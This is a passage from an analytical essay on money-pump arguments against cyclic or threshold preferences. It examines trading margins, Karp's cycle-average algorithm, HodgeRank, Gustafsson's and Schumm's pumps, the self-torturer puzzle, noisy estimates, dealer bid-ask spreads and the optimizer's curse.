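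We still need to find a column where the figure is exactly zero. We can follow a best route to an option on a cycle whose average is zero, then keep going round that cycle until the series has n trades. Each full lap adds zero to the total, so the series still has the best possible total for the option where it ends. No earlier entry in that option's column can be higher, and the smallest figure there is zero.

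Karp's algorithm takes roughly as many steps as the number of options times the number of arrows. For ten options, that is about 900 steps, compared with checking more than a million cycles one by one. The earlier methods it improved on repeatedly tested for a cycle with a negative total, and one such test is enough to check a single proposed margin. Karp's algorithm can also return the cycle with the largest average. An exploiter would want to know this cycle too, because it is the last to become unprofitable as the margin rises.

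In practice, the algorithm is hard to use because it needs the value of every swap. An agent that has examined only some swaps can calculate the margin for those, but a swap it hasn't considered might complete a cycle that takes a larger margin to stop.

### Separating the utility from the cycle

Karp's algorithm finds the worst cycle. It can also be useful to know how much of an agent's valuations a utility function could explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed a method for this in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), while studying how to rank things like films from incomplete ratings. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) calls the method HodgeRank and describes using a variant to rank 17,770 films from about 100 million Netflix ratings.

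HodgeRank fits a utility function to the numbers on the arrows by minimising the sum of the squared differences between those numbers and the differences in utility. It requires w(y→x) = −w(x→y), so it can't represent the man who would pay $5 to exchange his mug in either direction. The part that the utility function doesn't explain is purely cyclic, meaning that the total flowing into each option equals the total flowing out.

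In a cycle of three options, this balance means that the cyclic part must be the same on every leg. The utility part adds up to zero round the cycle, so the cyclic part must be 12/3 = 4. HodgeRank therefore splits the example like this:

| Trade | Swap value | Utility part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Y → Z | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Z → X | 1 | −3 | 4 |

The utility part is the same as the price limits with a margin of 4, so here the margin removes exactly the cyclic part and leaves an agent that trades as if it had utilities of 0, 2 and 3.

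The dean's candidate has a utility part of $10, −$10 and $0 and a cyclic part of $40 on every leg. Once she adopts a safe margin, she will still pay up to $10 to exchange A for C, but she won't make either of her other two original trades unless she is paid to. Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles need not come from error or noise. Hers doesn't, so a margin would suppress considered preferences about rank and salary.

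Their food example is more favourable. Gourmets might disagree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all of them would prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. If one agent had valuations like these, a margin large enough to stop the cycles within each group could still let it trade a hot dog for truffles.

With more than three options, HodgeRank can give a larger margin than the agent needs, because it minimises the sum of squared errors rather than the largest error. Suppose an agent with four options would pay 12 to exchange X for Y, would need 12 to change back, and would make any other swap for free but would not pay for it. HodgeRank gives X a utility of −3, Y a utility of 3, and the other two options 0. The utility difference between X and Y is then 6 instead of 12, so the largest error is 6, and a margin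 of 6 is safe. But the largest cycle average is only 12/3 = 4. Utilities of 0 for X, 8 for Y and 4 for the others reduce every error to 4 or less, so a margin of 4 is enough.

Jiang and colleagues also divide the cyclic part into inconsistencies that appear in triangles of options and those that appear only in longer loops. If the agent has compared every pair, and the values round every triangle add up to zero, then a single utility function explains all the values. However, checking triangles is not enough to set a margin. Suppose four options form a cycle in which each swap is worth 3, while the swaps between opposite options are worth 0. Every triangle has two swaps worth 3 and one worth 0, an average of 2, so a margin of 2 stops them all. The four-step cycle averages 3, so an exploiter can still take almost 4 a round at that margin.

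If the values are symmetric for every pair, a margin three times as large as the triangles require is enough to stop every longer cycle. A cycle of n trades can be cut into n − 2 triangles whose totals add up to the cycle's total, so the cycle's average is less than three times the largest triangle average.

This limit no longer applies when the agent can't swap some of the options directly. Jiang and colleagues draw a loop of six options in which every triangle is consistent but the whole loop is not. Checking such an agent three options at a time would miss the inconsistency.

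### Larger stakes and negative values

A fixed margin can fail when the exploiter trades in bulk. Suppose the swaps in a cycle of three goods have an average value of 0.5 per unit, and the agent's margin is 2 per trade. If swap values grow in proportion to quantity, trading four units at a time raises the average to 2, and the margin still stops the cycle. Trading five units raises the average to 2.5, and the exploiter earns almost 1.5 a round. With 100 units, the average is 50 and the exploiter earns almost 144 a round.

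The exploiter can also combine different goods. A cycle of mugs and a cycle of pens might each have an average of 1.5 per trade, so a margin of 2 stops both. If he offers a mug and a pen together in each trade, and their values add, the average becomes 3 and the margin no longer stops the cycle.

These examples are consistent with the guarantee for nearly coherent agents, which requires that the agent's errors stay below its margin for every bundle someone might offer. Five mugs are a different option from one mug, and errors of 50 cents on one mug could easily become $50 on a hundred. In the bulk example, the agent could instead require an improvement of 0.5 per unit, which would stop the cycle at any quantity.

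Requiring a percentage improvement can fail even for an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one reader suggested treating every exchange as if it had some chance of going wrong, so that a new object would have to be worth, say, 10% more than the old one. One reply was that nobody could money-pump such an agent, though it would pass up some certain gains. Another was that the rule has a problem with options of negative value.

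Suppose the agent holds a lottery that it expects to cost it $100, and believes that any exchange has a 10% chance of leaving it with nothing, which would be an improvement. It will exchange this lottery for one with an expected cost of $110, because 90% of $110 is $99. It will then exchange that one for a lottery with an expected cost of $121, and so on. If its belief is false, every trade makes it worse off.

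A plain rule of "10% better" has the same defect. Under this rule, the agent exchanges x for y at price p when u(y) − p > 1.1 × u(x), so its margin is a tenth of u(x). If u(x) is −100, the margin is −10, and the agent will pay for trades that make it worse off. It will pay almost 1 to exchange an option worth −100 for one worth −109, then almost 19.9 to change back, which is more than twice what the improvement is worth. The two trades cost it almost 20.9 in total.

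The agent could avoid this particular loss by adding 1,000 to the utility of every option, which would make both options positive. This wouldn't change any swap value, because swap values depend only on differences in utility. But it would change any percentage of utility, which depends on where the agent happens to put zero.

A third answer in the LessWrong discussion was to sell the cautious agent insurance against failed exchanges. If it planned a hundred trades of objects worth $100 each, and believed that a tenth of the trades would fail, it should be willing to pay up to $1,000 for cover that it would never need. An agent that adopts a margin as a rule, without falsely believing that trades will fail, has no reason to buy the insurance.

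A margin set as a percentage of the swap's value fails for a different reason. It shrinks with the value, so it never stops a preference cycle. An agent that insists on keeping 10% of every swap's value will accept any price below 90% of it. In the cycle of 6, 5 and 1, the exploiter would still collect almost 10.8 of the 12 available.

Percentage margins work for quantities that are always positive, such as amounts of currency. Jiang and colleagues put exchange rates on a logarithmic scale. A percentage margin becomes a fixed one on that scale, as Weber's threshold does, so the cycle-average test applies. Suppose a trader's valuations of three currencies are inconsistent, and a round of exchanges at those valuations would cost him 2% of his money. If he insists on 1% more than his own valuation at each exchange, he is safe, because the three margins compound to about 3%. They would not protect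 him if the round cost 5%. The result is the same whether he trades $100 or $1 million.

Dziewulski uses a similar proportional threshold for consumers who choose bundles of goods. He assumes that a consumer always notices when a bundle grows by a certain factor, and his consistency test limits a geometric average around every cycle of purchases. Quantities of goods are never negative, so multiplying a bundle by this factor never makes it smaller, as the threshold requires.

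## Philosophical arguments: attempts to exploit an agent that ignores small differences

A trading margin works only if the agent turns down small improvements, even free ones. Several philosophers have tried to show that such an agent can still be exploited. Gustafsson holds that anyone who prefers one option to another would pay something to have it. Others start with an agent that is indifferent between options too close to tell apart, and try to derive a cycle of strict preferences from that indifference.

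The earlier options Low, Middle and High have utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1.8. The agent's threshold is 1, so it prefers High to Low but is indifferent between Middle and either of the others.

### Preferring an option and paying for it

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson states his principle about preferring and paying in terms of sourings. A souring of X is an option just like X except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as leaving the agent with slightly less money. The principle says that if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, the agent still prefers some souring of X to Y.

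Money comes in units, however, so if a swap is worth half a cent to you and the smallest coin is a cent, any payment would be more than you'd accept. Gustafsson therefore adds a version of the principle in which the exploiter charges by lottery. You might accept a one-in-four chance of paying a cent, which costs you a quarter of a cent on average. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but never risks a loss.

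*Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a post on LessWrong, argues that payments and probabilities can't be as small as we like. A lottery needs a physical process that produces the right probability. Thirty coins tossed together will all land heads about once in a billion tries, but nobody could toss enough coins to get a probability of one divided by Graham's number, which is far too large to write out. So an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by so little that it would refuse to pay even the smallest charge anyone could arrange. One reader replied that a one-in-a-billion chance of paying $1 is small enough for practical purposes. The writer answered that the agent's preferences are its own, so we can't decide for it what counts as small enough.

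This agent still trades, and if the swaps are free, it will go round the cycle any number of times. The writer admits that it is almost indistinguishable from an agent that values all three options equally. It is safe only because the exploiter cannot charge less than the smallest coin. The writer also sets aside any time or postage the agent would spend on each trade.

A margin trader refuses the same swaps even when they are free, so it doesn't matter how small a payment the exploiter can ask for. But it is willing to pay for some swaps, and it can accept Gustafsson's principle on either reading of "prefer". If preferring y to x means that w(x→y) is positive, the agent still prefers y to x after paying half that value. If it means that the agent would make the swap for free, the acceptance rule implies that it would also pay something. The margin trader does deny that it must make every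 swap with a positive value.

Gustafsson's discussion of plans in *Money-Pump Arguments* suggests an objection to this. He considers people who avoid a money pump by planning to refuse certain trades. If they still prefer a trade when it is offered, he argues, refusing it is irrational because it goes against their preference at that moment. If they have changed their preferences instead, they have admitted that something was wrong with the old ones. In that case, he writes, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". The dean's candidate faces the same dilemma if she adopts a $30 margin. She turns down contract B even though it is worth $30 more to her than contract C, so either she is acting against a preference or she no longer has it.

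I think this objection succeeds against anyone who offers a margin as proof that cyclic preferences are rational. It is much weaker against someone who only wants to stop losing money, since she can admit that her old preferences were a problem. It is also weaker when the swap values are noisy estimates. A person who estimates that a swap is worth 10 cents to her, and knows she is often wrong by 25 cents, need not have an all-things-considered preference for making it.

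### Small bonuses

The most direct way to turn indifference into a cycle is to break the ties with small payments. The argument, which *Money-Pump Arguments* traces to McClennen (1990), goes like this for High, Middle and Low:

1. The agent prefers High to Low, so it also prefers High with a small charge to Low.
2. It is indifferent between Middle and High, so it must prefer Middle to High with the charge.
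3. It must then also prefer Middle with some small charge of its own to High with its charge.
4. It is indifferent between Low and Middle, so it must prefer Low to Middle with its charge.

The agent now prefers Low to the charged Middle, the charged Middle to the charged High, and the charged High to Low. These strict preferences form a cycle that an exploiter can use.

Steps 2 and 4 assume that any charge, however small, breaks a tie, which is false for an agent with a threshold. With a charge of 0.1, High is still worth 1.7, yet step 2 requires the agent to prefer Middle, which is worth 0.9. The agent would prefer Middle only if the charge exceeded 1.9, but it stops preferring High to Low once the charge reaches 0.8, so no charge works for both steps. Paying bonuses doesn't help the exploiter either. He would have to pay more than 1.9 to move the agent from High to Middle and more than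 1.9 again to move it to Low, but could charge less than 0.8 for the return to High.

Gustafsson objected to this assumption himself in 2010. Suppose you are indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston. You might remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1, even though you would rather have Boston for free than for $1. Anyone who insists that you must then prefer the free trip to Austin is assuming that indifference is transitive, which is part of what they set out to prove.

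However, Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the traveller is still exploitable. Her indifference resembles the attitude of someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, and he has a scheme for such people called the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose she holds the Austin trip and knows that she will get these offers, in order, until she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 to keep Austin.
2. Pay $2 to keep Austin.
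3. Exchange Austin for Boston for free.
4. Exchange Austin for Boston and pay $1.

Gustafsson assumes the agent is cautious, meaning she avoids a choice that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. At the fourth offer she has no preference and might do either. At the third, refusing might therefore leave her paying $1 for Boston, which is worse than having it for free, so she would accept. At the second, she would be choosing between Austin for $2 and Boston for free, and again might do either. So at the first offer, refusing might leave her paying $2 for Austin. She pays $1 to avoid this, although she could have kept Austin for nothing.

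This scheme requires a traveller who always notices a dollar when the destination is the same but never when the destinations differ. It can't work on an agent that applies one threshold to overall value, even if the charges are large enough for it to notice. That agent would accept free Boston at the third offer only to avoid a charge larger than its threshold. But it might pay that charge at the fourth offer only if Boston, after the charge, were still within a threshold of Austin, so Boston would have to be worth more than Austin. By the same reasoning, it would pay at the first offer only if Austin, after the much larger second charge, were still within a threshold of Boston, so Austin would have to be worth more than Boston, which contradicts the previous requirement.

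The traveller can defend herself more simply by always keeping what she holds when she has no preference. She then knows that refusing every offer leaves her with Austin for free, so she has no reason to pay. Gustafsson thinks she could abandon this policy at the fourth offer without being irrational, so he denies that rationality requires it. Even if he is right, the policy protects her as long as she keeps to it and knows that she will.

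### Bundles

George Schumm proposed a construction in 1987 that needs no payments. His chooser compares boxes, each containing a red ball, a green ball and a blue ball. Gustafsson notes that Ng had given a similar example in 1977, with differences too small to notice in three equally important dimensions. Suppose the balls have these values, and the chooser can't see a difference of 1 or less in any colour:

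| Box | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Middle | Low |
| 2 | Low | High | Middle |
| 3 | Middle | Low | High |

He prefers box 1 to box 2 because the red ball in box 1 is noticeably better and he sees no difference between the green balls or between the blue ones. He prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green balls, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue ones. His strict preferences therefore form a cycle, although he has no cycle in any one colour.

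The boxes are in fact equally good, because each contains one High, one Middle and one Low ball, worth 2.7 in total. When the chooser exchanges box 2 for box 1, he counts the 1.8 he gains on the red ball but misses the 0.9 he loses on each of the other two.

Schumm concluded that nobody can plausibly give up the transitivity of indifference and keep the transitivity of preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, agrees with Hansson and Gustafsson that this conclusion goes too far, because Schumm's construction needs the same kind of intransitive indifference in all three dimensions. If the chooser could see every difference in green, for instance, he would notice that box 2 has a better green ball than box 1 and would have to weigh the green ball against the red one.

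Another reply doesn't depend on how many dimensions are affected. An agent that adds up the values first and applies its threshold to the total will be indifferent between all three boxes.

A trading margin can protect the chooser even if he goes on ignoring small differences in each colour, but it must be larger than one might expect. If he values swaps by the differences he notices, each exchange is worth 1.8 to him, so an exploiter can take almost 5.4 a round unless the margin is at least 1.8. More generally, the differences he misses can add up to at most three thresholds, one for each colour. His swap values are therefore never wrong by more than 3, which makes him nearly coherent, so a margin of 3 protects him whatever the boxes contain. The margin needed for this guarantee rises with the number of attributes. A buyer who compared houses on 30 features in this way would need a margin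 of 30 thresholds.

### Lotteries

Gustafsson's 2010 construction replaces the three colours with three events, exactly one of which will happen. The agent then needs intransitive indifference over only one set of options. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains the same construction, which looks like this for our agent:

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | High | Low | Middle |
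| G2 | Low | Middle | High |
| G3 | Middle | High | Low |

The argument relies on a dominance principle. An agent should prefer one lottery to another if it likes the first lottery's outcome at least as much in every event and strictly prefers it in some event with positive probability. G1 has the better outcome in event 1, and the agent is indifferent between the outcomes in the other two events, so it should prefer G1 to G2. It should also prefer G2 to G3 because of event 3, and G3 to G1 because of event 2, which again creates a strict cycle.

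The milder of Mongin's two objections is that the exploiter can't control how likely the agent thinks the events are. He could use a roulette wheel, but the agent might not believe what he tells it about the wheel. If the agent is certain that event 2 won't happen, it has no reason to prefer G3 to G1, and the cycle is broken. Mongin describes the remaining preferences as well behaved, which seems too generous. The agent still prefers G1 to G2 and G2 to G3, but it is indifferent between G1 and G3 by an indifference principle that Mongin himself states, so its strict preferences are not transitive.

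His main objection is that preferences may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061) for the following year. The three events are his being in excellent, fair or mediocre shape by then. In excellent shape, he would find all the climbs equally dull, and in mediocre shape equally horrendous. He would care about height only in fair shape, and then he would prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but not notice the smaller differences. If the exploiter builds the lotteries from these events, only one of the three comparisons gives a strict preference, instead of the three strict preferences that a cycle needs.

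The exploiter could let a roulette wheel choose the climb instead. Mongin replies that the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness whichever colour came up, so he would have no definite preference given a colour. I find this reply less convincing. If the climber already had a preference while he was unsure of his fitness, an unrelated spin gives him no reason to change it. But he may have formed that preference on the assumption that he would be in fair shape, and in that case Mongin's reply holds.

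A margin trader can resist the argument even if its beliefs and preferences are exactly as Gustafsson needs. If the events are equally likely, the expected utilities are:

- G1: (1.8 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.9
- G2: (0 + 0.9 + 1.8)/3 = 0.9
- G3: (0.9 + 1.8 + 0)/3 = 0.9

This holds for any three utilities, because each lottery contains each outcome once. An agent that applies its margin to the whole lottery therefore values every swap at zero and refuses them all. If the events aren't equally likely, some swaps may be worth making. For example, if event 1 has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, G1 is worth 1.53 and G2 only 0.27, so the agent will exchange G2 for G1. But it won't complete a cycle, because the differences come from one utility function and so sum to zero around the cycle.

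The agent has escaped by violating the dominance principle. Is this a fault, or is it just the price of safety?

For these three lotteries, I don't think it is a fault. The principle treats indifference as if nothing were lost. When the agent exchanges G2 for G1, it gains 1.8 in event 1 but loses 0.9 in each of the other events. If those losses are real, an agent that ignores them makes a mistake, and it loses nothing by refusing the exchange. The agent also obeys a weaker principle that, according to Mongin, everyone accepts: if you strictly prefer the outcome of one lottery in every event, you should prefer that lottery. The agent obeys it because a gap that is larger than the threshold in every event is also larger on average.

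Other violations of the dominance principle do make the agent worse off. Suppose a free swap would replace Low with High in event 1 and change nothing in the other events. The agent can't lose, and its expected gain is 1.8/3 = 0.6. But this is below its threshold, so it refuses, although the dominance principle rightly requires it to accept.

The agent could avoid this loss by making an exception for free swaps that are noticeably better in one event and leave the outcome in every other event exactly the same. This exception is safe because every swap it allows raises the agent's expected utility. But the agent can't safely treat outcomes as equal merely because it can't tell them apart.

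### Thresholds on separate attributes

Schumm's chooser gets into trouble because he applies a threshold to each colour before adding up the values. The dominance principle has the same effect, with events in place of colours. An even simpler rule of this kind is the lexicographic semiorder, which Amos Tversky described in 1969 and used to design an experiment on intransitive choice. For options with two attributes, a and b, the agent prefers x to y if either:

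- a(x) − a(y) > δ, or
- a(x) and a(y) differ by no more than δ, and b(x) > b(y).

An agent can choose by one attribute when it notices a difference in that attribute, and by a second attribute otherwise. Gustafsson's coffee drinker follows this rule, with taste first and low sugar intake second. His cycle gets longer when the steps are smaller. If he notices only differences of more than one lump of sugar, and each cup has a hundredth of a lump less than the one before, he could trade down 101 times for his health and then trade straight back to the first cup for its taste.

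The rule produces cycles because it discards the sizes of the differences, and it would do so even without a threshold. *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions an example from May (1954) in which someone judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever is better on at least two. Suppose option X ranks first, second and third on the three criteria, Y ranks third, first and second, and Z ranks second, third and first. Y beats X on the second and third criteria, so this person prefers Y to X. They likewise prefer Z to Y and X to Z, which completes the cycle. A threshold on total value avoids this problem because the agent includes the size of every difference in the total before it ignores anything.

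Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer shows how much harm a threshold on one attribute can do. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings numbered from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out different settings, then must either leave the dial where it was or advance it by one and receive $10,000. Apart from these trials, he can never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every week he has a reason to advance. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

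His preferences form a cycle because he prefers each setting to the one before but prefers 0 to 1,000. He ends up much worse off without needing an exploiter to lead him round the cycle, and he never gets back to the start.

A trading margin doesn't help the self-torturer if he ignores increases in pain too small to feel when he values each swap. Every advance then looks like a gain of $10,000, so a margin below $10,000 lets him take all 1,000 steps, and a margin of $10,000 stops him from taking even the first. He would do better to estimate the harm from each step, perhaps by using his weekly trials to compare distant settings.

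Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing $40 for the first step, $80 for the second, and so on, up to $40,000 for the last. The total harm at setting 1,000 is about $20 million, which leaves him about $10 million worse off than at the start. If he counts the harm and has no margin, he stops at setting 249, where he is $1,245,000 better off than at the start. With a margin of $2,000, he stops at 199 and is $1,194,000 better off. Compared with stopping at 249, the margin costs him $51,000, and ignoring the harm he can't feel costs him more than $11 million.

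Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. Gustafsson's objection to plans applies here, because at the stopping point the man still prefers to take one more step. If he has counted the unfelt harm, he no longer wants to take that step and doesn't need a plan to stop.

### An agent that looks ahead

So far the margin trader has mostly judged each offer by itself. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents the Upfront Money Pump, in which the dean's candidate pays to keep contract A because she foresees where the dean's later offers would lead. Accepting any offer ends the bargaining, so the argument, unlike an earlier pump for agents with foresight, doesn't require her to trust her own judgment after she has already made an irrational choice. If her preferences are robust to differences of a cent,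 a longer series of offers can make her pay over $1 million at the start.

Whether a margin stops this pump depends on what she counts as already hers. Suppose her swap values are $50 for moving from A to C, $30 from C to B and $40 from B to A, and her margin is $30. The dean announces that she can keep A for $27. If she refuses, he will offer her B for $18, and if she refuses that, C for $19. If she compares each offer with the contract she holds, she won't pay $27 for A because she already has it. She also turns down B, but she buys C because her surplus of $31 exceeds her margin.

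But suppose she compares each offer with what she expects to end up with if she refuses. She would buy C at the last offer. B is worth $30 more than C and costs $1 less, so she would take B at the second offer. Keeping A for $27 is worth $40 more than buying B for $18 and costs $9 more. The surplus is again $31, so she pays the dean $27 and gets no new contract in return.

Each of her three surpluses has to exceed the margin. When we add them, the two later prices cancel, and the most the dean can charge at the start is just under $120 − 3m. So she needs a margin of $40, equal to the cycle average, just as she does against a dean who trades her round the whole cycle. Counting only the contract in her hand wouldn't let her use a smaller margin, because the dean can return to his original order of offers and pay her a cent to take B.

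## Probability models: random error, repeated offers and selected offers

The dean's candidate puts the same value on a swap every time she sees it. Suppose instead that an agent's estimate contains a new random error at each offer, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. About a third of the errors are larger than σ in absolute value, and about one in twenty is larger than 2σ. A margin as large as the largest possible error protects a nearly coherent agent, but normal errors have no maximum size, so that guarantee doesn't apply here.

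### A fresh error at each offer

Take two mugs of equal true value. The agent holds one, and an exploiter offers the other at price p. The agent's estimate of the swap is pure error, so it accepts when the error exceeds m + p:

**chance of accepting = 1 − Φ((m + p)/σ)**

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Once the agent accepts, the exploiter offers the first mug back on the same terms. After two acceptances, the agent has its original mug back and has lost 2p, although it has no stable preference for either mug.

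A higher price brings in more per sale but sells less often. The exploiter's expected takings per offer are p times the chance of accepting, and his best price depends on the margin:

| Margin | Best price | Chance of accepting | Expected takings per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75σ | 22.6% | 0.170σ |
| σ | 0.51σ | 6.5% | 0.033σ |
| 2σ | 0.37σ | 0.89% | 0.0033σ |
| 3σ | 0.28σ | 0.05% | 0.00015σ |

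If σ is $1, the exploiter expects to make 17 cents per offer from an agent with no margin and a third of a cent from one with a $2 margin, about a fiftieth as much. An exploiter who could read the agent's estimate before naming his price would make more, averaging about 0.40σ per offer with no margin and 0.0085σ with a margin of 2σ.

The table also covers mugs of unequal value, provided the exploiter can pay as well as charge. If one mug is worth $3 more, he adds $3 to his price when he sells the better one and subtracts $3 when he sells the worse one, so the adjustments cancel over a round trip.

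### Repeated offers

The tail of a normal distribution never reaches zero, so no finite margin reduces the exploiter's expected takings to zero. With a margin of 2σ, he needs about 300 offers to collect σ in expectation. With 3σ he needs about 6,900, and with 4σ about 370,000. If offers are free and unlimited, he can still take any sum from the agent, and a larger margin only delays the loss.

Someone who made an offer every minute for eight hours a day would need over two years to collect σ from an agent with a margin of 4σ. A computer program could make offers much faster and might need only an afternoon.

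The agent could do better by remembering and averaging its past estimates. After n estimates of the difference between the same two mugs, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. After 100, an error of 0.75σ is 7.5 standard deviations out and practically never happens. The exploiter can lower his price, but an agent that bought the second mug because the average favoured it will pay to go back only once the average favours the first. Such reversals become rarer and smaller as the average settles, so the exploiter's total expected takings stay finite even if the agent has no margin and the offers never end. Memory only helps with options the agent has met before, so an exploiter with an endless supply of new mugs gets a fresh error every time.

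Limiting the number of offers is simpler. If an agent has a margin of 2σ and considers at most 100 offers from the same person, its expected loss to that person is at most 0.33σ, but it will miss any good offer the person makes after the hundredth.

A softer version of the limit raises the margin with each offer. If the margin at the kth offer is 2σ√(ln k), the exploiter's expected gain from that offer is at most 0.40σ/k², and his expected total gain is less than 0.66σ however many offers he makes. But the margin reaches 4.3σ by the hundredth offer and 7.4σ by the millionth, so an exploiter who makes enough offers can cause the agent to refuse almost every trade.

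I think charging for offers is the best of these remedies when the agent can enforce it. The exploiter gives up once the fee for making an offer, accepted or not, exceeds what he expects to gain from it. That takes a fee of 0.170σ with no margin, but only 0.0034σ with a margin of 2σ, which is about a third of a cent when σ is $1. Few honest traders would mind paying that. The exploiter's own costs have the same effect, so if each offer costs him a cent in time or postage, the $2 margin makes the scheme unprofitable even without a fee.

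### The best margin for a single offer

Most agents don't spend their time with someone who offers only mugs of equal value. Suppose that the true gains from the offers an agent receives, after the price, are normally distributed with mean μ0 and variance τ². The agent sees only an estimate of each gain, with an error of standard deviation σ. Its best guess at the true gain is a weighted average of the estimate and the usual gain:

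**best guess = (τ² × estimate + σ² × μ0) / (τ² + σ²)**

The noisier the estimate, the more weight the usual gain receives. The agent should accept when the best guess is positive, which means when

**estimate > −μ0σ²/τ².**

The right-hand side is the best margin for a single offer. If μ0 is zero, the best margin is zero, however large σ is, because an error is as likely to make an offer look worse than it is as to make it look better. If μ0 is positive, the best margin is negative, and the agent should accept some offers that look slightly bad. If μ0 is negative, offers are bad on average, and noise justifies a positive margin.

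For example, let μ0 be −1 and τ be 2. The best margin is then 0.25 if σ is 1, and 1 if σ is 2. When σ is 2 and an offer looks like a gain of 0.5, the best guess of its true gain is (4 × 0.5 − 4 × 1)/8 = −0.25, so the agent should refuse it.

The benefit of the best margin may be small. It raises the agent's average gain per offer from 0.318 to 0.322 when σ = 1, and from 0.168 to 0.200 when σ = 2. A margin of 2σ, which worked well against the exploiter with two mugs, would cut that average to 0.080 because the agent would refuse so many good trades.

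A price can make offers bad on average. If the swaps an agent is offered are worth zero on average before payment, the average gain at price p is −p, and the best margin is pσ²/τ². When σ and τ are equal, the margin is p, so a swap has to look worth twice its price.

This is a percentage margin, which never stops a stable preference cycle, and it does little against random error either. The exploiter with two mugs can halve his price and sell just as often, so he still expects 0.085σ per offer. The agent has assumed that true gains vary widely, but his swaps are all worth exactly zero before payment, so τ is zero for them. As τ approaches zero, the formula's margin grows without limit at any positive price, so an agent that knew it was dealing with him would never pay him anything.

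### Dealing with someone who knows more

Offers may be bad on average because the people who make them know more than the agent does. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) analysed this problem for a stock-exchange dealer, who has to quote one price at which he will sell a share (the ask) and another at which he will buy (the bid). Other economists had explained the gap between the two by the dealer's cost of holding shares. Glosten and Milgrom showed that a dealer with no costs, and with enough competition to keep his expected profit at zero, would still quote two different prices.

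In Glosten and Milgrom's example, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or $11. If the two values are equally likely, the dealer's estimate is $6. One customer in ten is an insider who knows the true value. The other nine are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons of their own. If the dealer bought and sold at $6, he would lose $5 to every insider and gain nothing from anyone else. If he sells at $6.50 and buys at $5.50, he loses $4.50 to the insider and makes 50 cents from each of the other nine, so he breaks even. With two insiders in ten, he would have to sell at $7 and buy at $5 to break even. Glosten and Milgrom prove more generally that, other things equal, the gap between the two prices widens when insiders become more numerous or better informed.

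The ask of $6.50 is also what the dealer will think the share is worth after someone buys it. A customer buys with a probability of 55% if the share is worth $11 and 45% if it is worth $1, so a purchase raises the chance of $11 from 50% to 55%. The dealer has already allowed for this in his price, so he has no reason to regret the sale. An agent can treat a swap the same way by estimating its value given that the other person wants to make it.

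After that sale, the dealer quotes $6.99 and $6.00. The gap between the two prices tends to shrink as trades reveal what the insiders know. A dealer who forgot each trade would keep selling to the same insider at $6.50, much as an agent that forgets its estimates keeps paying for mugs.

Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price Trade Size and Information in Securities Markets*, extended this line of work to orders of different sizes and found that an order's size affects the price because it changes what people believe the asset is worth. An agent therefore has another reason to be careful about bulk offers, besides the larger errors it may make on them.

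According to a passage on market making quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), a wider gap both reduces the dealer's losses to informed traders and increases his income from the rest. A trading margin can't raise income this way, because an agent that refuses an honest trader's offer collects nothing from him. The dealer also needs to know how many of his customers are insiders, and Glosten and Milgrom assume that he does. An agent trading with strangers may not know how many of them are insiders.

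Too much caution can be self-perpetuating. Glosten and Milgrom also consider uninformed customers who drop out as the price gets worse. In one case with 30% insiders, no selling price lets the dealer break even, so he stops selling. He then can't learn from further sales, and that side of the market stays shut until the information comes out some other way. An agent with a very large margin may similarly make too few trades to discover that the people it deals with have become more honest.

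### Choosing the best-looking option

An agent can also select bad offers for itself by picking whichever one looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Their simplest example has three options, all with a true value of zero, whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The highest estimate averages 0.85σ, so someone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by that much on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their figures for average disappointment with other numbers of options, which are 0.56σ for two, 1.03σ for four and 1.54σ for ten.

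Ben-Haim also gives a short proof. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. Since b is truly at least as good as a, and a's estimate is at least as high as b's,

estimate(a) − true(a) ≥ estimate(a) − true(b) ≥ estimate(b) − true(b).

The last difference averages zero because b's estimate is unbiased, so the first must average at least zero.

The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because the agent is then more likely to pick the best option. But it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. After a reader found an error in the simulation, Smith and Winkler corrected the average disappointment in 2007 from 0.22σ to 0.54σ for three options whose true values are σ apart. With gaps of 2σ, the corrected average is 0.21σ, even though the agent picks the best option 92% of the time.

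An exploiter can take advantage of this by offering the agent a choice of ten equal mugs at the same price. If the agent's errors on the ten swaps are independent and it has no margin, the exploiter can charge about 1.16σ and expect to make 0.85σ from each set of ten, five times what he expects from offering a single mug. If the agent has a margin of 2σ, he expects 0.032σ, almost ten times the single-mug figure for that margin. A margin that suits single offers may therefore be too small for an agent that chooses among several.

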